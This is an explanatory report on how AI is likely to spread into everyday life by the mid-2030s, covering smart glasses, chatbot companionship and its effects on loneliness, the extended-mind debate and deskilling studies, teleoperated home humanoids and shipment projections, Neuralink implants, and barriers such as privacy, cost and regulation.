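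Smart glasses let wearers share what they see without holding up a phone. Companies shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses in the first half of 2026, of which Meta made 3.4 million, according to Omdia figures in Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge past four million units in early 2026* (2026). Omdia, a research firm, puts the increase over a year earlier at 127%, while another firm, Counterpoint, puts it at 263%, probably because they count different products. FutureFive's *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%* (2026) reports that 96% of the glasses Counterpoint counted have no display, so wearers hear answers mainly through small speakers.

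Growth may already be slowing. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's glasses, reported in October that revenue from wearable devices had risen 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That figure also includes glasses with built-in hearing aids. But more companies are entering the market. The eyewear retailer Warby Parker planned to start delivering glasses developed with Google and Samsung in mid-December, according to NewsBreak's *Warby Parker Reports Q3 Revenue Growth* (2026).

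If companies sell about nine million pairs of AI glasses in 2026 and sales grow by 30% a year, they will sell about 95 million pairs in 2035. That would make the glasses a familiar product, but people buy more than a billion smartphones a year. For most people, the phone will probably still be AI's main camera and microphone in the mid-2030s.

Some homes already contain AI that listens or watches and responds to what happens there, though few of the owners would say they live with a robot. About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, and about a fifth have a doorbell with AI features, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

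### Chatbots as company

Companionship requires even less capability than answering questions. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it.

Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support, and fewer use them for companionship. The true shares could be higher because some people may not want to admit to either.

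Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI companions are good for people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the business professor Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. The benefit appeared right after a conversation and recurred throughout a week of daily use.

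A longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025 was less encouraging. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or in one of two voices, and on personal or impersonal topics. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so it is unclear whether heavy use made them lonely or lonely people used it more. Both studies' findings could be true, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening and still take time away from friends.

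Even rare problems affect many people at this scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that share still holds, about 1.8 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users show these signs.

Companion robots may help some older people. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots that offered older people emotional support, conversation or physical help. The review reported benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about safety and ease of use. Companies are developing very lifelike humanoids for companionship, though Linda Sui of Smart Analytics Global told Hindustan Times that their commercial potential is unproven.

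Chatbots can already keep people company at almost no extra cost, so their use as companions seems likely to grow long before robots can do housework. By the mid-2030s, using AI for emotional support could be about as common as using it for general questions is now.

### Can a chatbot be part of someone's mind?

People also use AI to think, asking it to plan a trip, draft a difficult letter or check an argument. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool used this way can become part of a person's mind.

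*The Extended Mind*, a paper by Clark and Chalmers, compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because he uses the notebook as she uses her memory. Their principle is that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

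They don't apply this to every tool someone happens to use. They list four features that make Otto's notebook count, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary:

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| It is always there when the person needs it | Yes | Usually, with a phone and a connection |
| It is easy to consult | Yes | Yes |
| The person trusts it without checking | Yes | Sometimes, but it can be wrong |
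| The person accepted its contents earlier | Yes, he wrote them | Not if the answer is new |

A chatbot that stores someone's notes and appointments fits this description fairly well. But using one to write a new legal argument is more like asking a colleague, because the user has never considered the argument before.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always thought with the help of tools, so it is a mistake to see AI simply as a replacement for human thought. He cites research showing that professional Go players began to make more original moves after AI programs surpassed them. But he also says people need to learn when to trust an AI system and when to check it. As the table shows, a chatbot fits the 1998 description better when someone trusts it more automatically, but its mistakes can then do more harm.

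The main objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. A mathematician may need a pencil to solve a problem, but the pencil isn't doing any mathematics. Clark replies that the argument depends on whether the tool does a job that people would call thinking if a brain did it, not on mere contact with the tool. This reply works better for AI than for pencils, since a chatbot can solve the problem itself. But if the chatbot solves the whole problem, it may make more sense to say that the user handed the thinking over to it.

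Whichever side is right, it matters what people can still do without the tool. Two studies from 2025 suggest that they can lose skills or fail to learn them:

- In Poland, researchers studied experienced doctors at four clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors had found at least one growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before its introduction. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4%.
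- In Turkey, nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better while practising, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

The Turkish study is stronger evidence of cause and effect because it was a randomised experiment. The Polish researchers only compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload could have changed between them.

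On the extended-mind view, a doctor who does worse without AI hasn't necessarily become a worse doctor, just as Otto isn't ignorant as long as he has his notebook. But Otto controls his notebook, while a company can change a chatbot, raise its price or withdraw it. By the mid-2030s, many people who began using AI at school will never have done some kinds of thinking without it. The results in Turkey suggest that how well they can think without AI will depend heavily on whether their software gave them answers or made them work things out.

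### Robots that arrive before they are ready

Gottfried and colleagues report that about one in ten American adults have a robot vacuum with AI features. These machines are useful because they do one simple job and do little damage when they fail. A humanoid for the home has to do many jobs, and no humanoid can yet do them reliably.

The best test so far comes from Figure, which sent humanoids into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. They had practised these chores elsewhere but had no training in the homes they visited. They completed 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for an otherwise similar model that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. If each chore has a 56% chance of success and failures are independent,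 a robot would finish all three only about 18% of the time (0.56³). Figure reported these results itself, and the robot isn't on sale.

1X, another American company, is trying to sell a robot before it can work alone. Its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Market Business News reports that 1X planned to start US deliveries in 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027. NEO will arrive with basic skills, and for harder chores the owner can book a session with a 1X employee who steers the robot remotely.

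SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains that the employee in these sessions wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two cameras in NEO's head. The owner has to approve the connection, and lights on the robot's head change colour while someone else is in control. The software is supposed to blur people, and the owner can mark rooms that NEO may not enter. However, blurring people still leaves things like letters on a table visible, and NEO can't clean the rooms it is kept out of.

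No figure seems to exist for how much of NEO's work people do remotely. In one early press trial, a person controlled everything the robot did. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one item of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. 1X uses the remote sessions as training data, so NEO should need less help over time.

Other companies sell the work instead of the robot. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean a home with a humanoid, according to Hindustan Times. At that price, NEO's monthly fee would buy a little over eight hours of cleaning. Someone who wants less than that would pay less by hiring a robot by the hour than by renting one, and the company would handle any breakdowns.

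Robots controlled by remote operators could enter homes years before AI can do housework alone. The work would not be fully automated, but owners would still have a machine in the kitchen putting away the plates.

### A humanoid in how many homes?

Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years, according to Rachman and colleagues. Two years earlier he would have said "maybe 10 years", and a year before that, probably not in his lifetime. Even if the robots are good enough by then, companies will still have to build them.

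A simple projection shows how many there could be. Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026. If shipments grow by the same factor, g, every year, the total for the 11 years from 2026 through 2036 is

total = 60,000 × (g¹¹ − 1) / (g − 1)

If shipments grow 50% a year, g is 1.5 and the total is 60,000 × (86.5 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 10 million. If they double every year, g is 2 and the total is 60,000 × 2,047 ≈ 123 million. The world has about 8.3 billion people, or about 2.4 billion households at roughly 3.5 people each.

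| Yearly growth | Shipped in 2036 | Total, 2026–2036 | Compared with today's households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 million | 10 million | One robot for every 230 |
| Doubling | 61 million | 123 million | One robot for every 19 |
| Tripling | 3.5 billion | 5.3 billion | More than two robots each |

Shipments nearly tripled in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but the last row shows why that growth is unlikely to continue for ten years. Even doubling every year would be extraordinary, because by 2036 the world's factories would have to make two-thirds as many humanoids as the roughly 90 million cars and other motor vehicles they now make each year. A humanoid contains much less material than a car (NEO weighs 30 kilograms), but its motors and hands are hard to make.

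Ten million humanoids in 11 years would be a great success compared with the growth of industrial robots. Market Business News reports that factories worldwide had about five million industrial robots in 2025, more than 60 years after the first one went to work, and that yearly installations rose by 11%.

The starting figure matters less than the growth rate. Rachman and colleagues cite a higher estimate of 82,000 humanoids for 2026, which would raise the totals to 14 million and 168 million. Wear would also have little effect. Even if every robot broke after five years, 119 million of the 123 million would still be working at the end of 2036, because nearly all would have been built within the previous five years.

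The share of robots that go to homes matters much more. Most humanoids now go to entertainment, data collection and research, and households will compete with factories and warehouses for the rest. If shipments doubled every year and half went to homes, only about one home in 40 would have a humanoid. Even if every robot went to a different household, shipments would have to grow by about 115% a year for a decade to reach one home in ten.

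Humanoids will probably still be unusual in homes in 2036, though they could be fairly common in rich neighbourhoods. Many more people may encounter robots at work, in shops or in care homes, where one robot could serve many people. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry food, restock cupboards and collect laundry, leaving staff more time to talk to residents. Simpler machines, such as robot vacuums and mowers, could spread much faster than humanoids.

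### Connecting AI to the brain

Brain implants provide the closest connection between people and computers, but far fewer people have them than use the other technologies here. BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026), an anonymous tracker, estimates that about 100 people had received long-term implants that read signals from the brain's outer layer by March 2026. More than 200,000 people have other brain implants, mostly to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain, but these don't connect them to AI.

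Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said it had 21 participants in January 2026. In July 2024, Musk had predicted about a thousand by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven of the 21 had their operations at one London hospital in the last three months of 2025, so the pace was increasing by then. But no health authority has approved the implant for general use.

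The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, was paralyzed below the neck in a 2016 accident. Before the operation, he had to tap a screen with a stick in his mouth. Neuralink's robot inserted fine threads into the part of his brain that controls movement, and software turns his intention to move into cursor movements. The implant only sends signals out, and whatever the computer sends back still reaches Arbaugh through his eyes and ears. Vance therefore overstates the connection in *The Merge* by describing it as having AI "fused right into his brain".

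For people like him, the benefits can be large. One participant, a medical student, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In November 2026, Neuralink showed a participant using his implant to instruct an AI agent, which carried out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one person had tested this prototype and that the company had not published its speed or accuracy.

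A healthy person has little reason to want a brain implant. Most people speak at well over 100 words a minute, so they can already instruct an AI agent faster by voice than they could with the implant, and without surgery. Even if the number of people with such implants doubled every year, it would grow from 100 to only about 100,000 by early 2036, fewer than one person in 80,000. In the mid-2030s, implants will almost certainly still be medical devices, and most people will connect to AI through phones, glasses and speakers.

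### What could slow it down

Distrust has not stopped people from using chatbots. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about two-thirds of American adults thought AI was advancing too fast, and 40% expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, far more than expected it to help. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, even though they are much more likely to use chatbots than people over 65. Distrust may matter more among people who don't use chatbots. About seven in ten of them said they were unlikely to try one in the next year, most often because they weren't interested, but also because they worried about privacy and accuracy.

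Privacy is a bigger obstacle for devices that record other people. Someone who buys smart glasses can accept the risk for themselves, but not for everyone they look at. EconoTimes reports that European data-protection regulators have recommended clearer signals that the glasses are recording. But a signal doesn't give passers-by much choice, and cafés, schools or employers may ban the glasses.

In home robots, privacy conflicts with usefulness. 1X says customers who buy its home robot, NEO, can refuse to share their data, but its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers share data from their homes to help the robot improve. If most of them refused, NEO would learn more slowly and need remote operators for longer, which also raises privacy concerns.

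Cost hardly slows the spread of chatbots, because most people use them for free. About 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or roughly one in 12 of its weekly users. By contrast, a $20,000 humanoid robot costs more than the world's annual economic output per person, which is about $14,000. Robot prices have fallen quickly and could fall much further, but even at $5,000 most of the world's households couldn't afford one.

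Laws affect particular uses more than AI as a whole. In July 2026, China brought in rules on AI services that imitate people. The draft would have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours and step in when users showed signs of addiction. Rules like these could limit AI companions, whose makers profit from longer conversations, while barely affecting someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

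The US ban on imports of Chinese humanoids could have a larger effect on homes. The government cited data security, according to Hindustan Times. The two biggest manufacturers, AgiBot and Unitree, are Chinese and account for about 75% of shipments worldwide, so American buyers will have fewer robots to choose from and will probably pay more, at least until domestic companies can make them in large numbers. Home robots may become common first in China, where households face no such ban.
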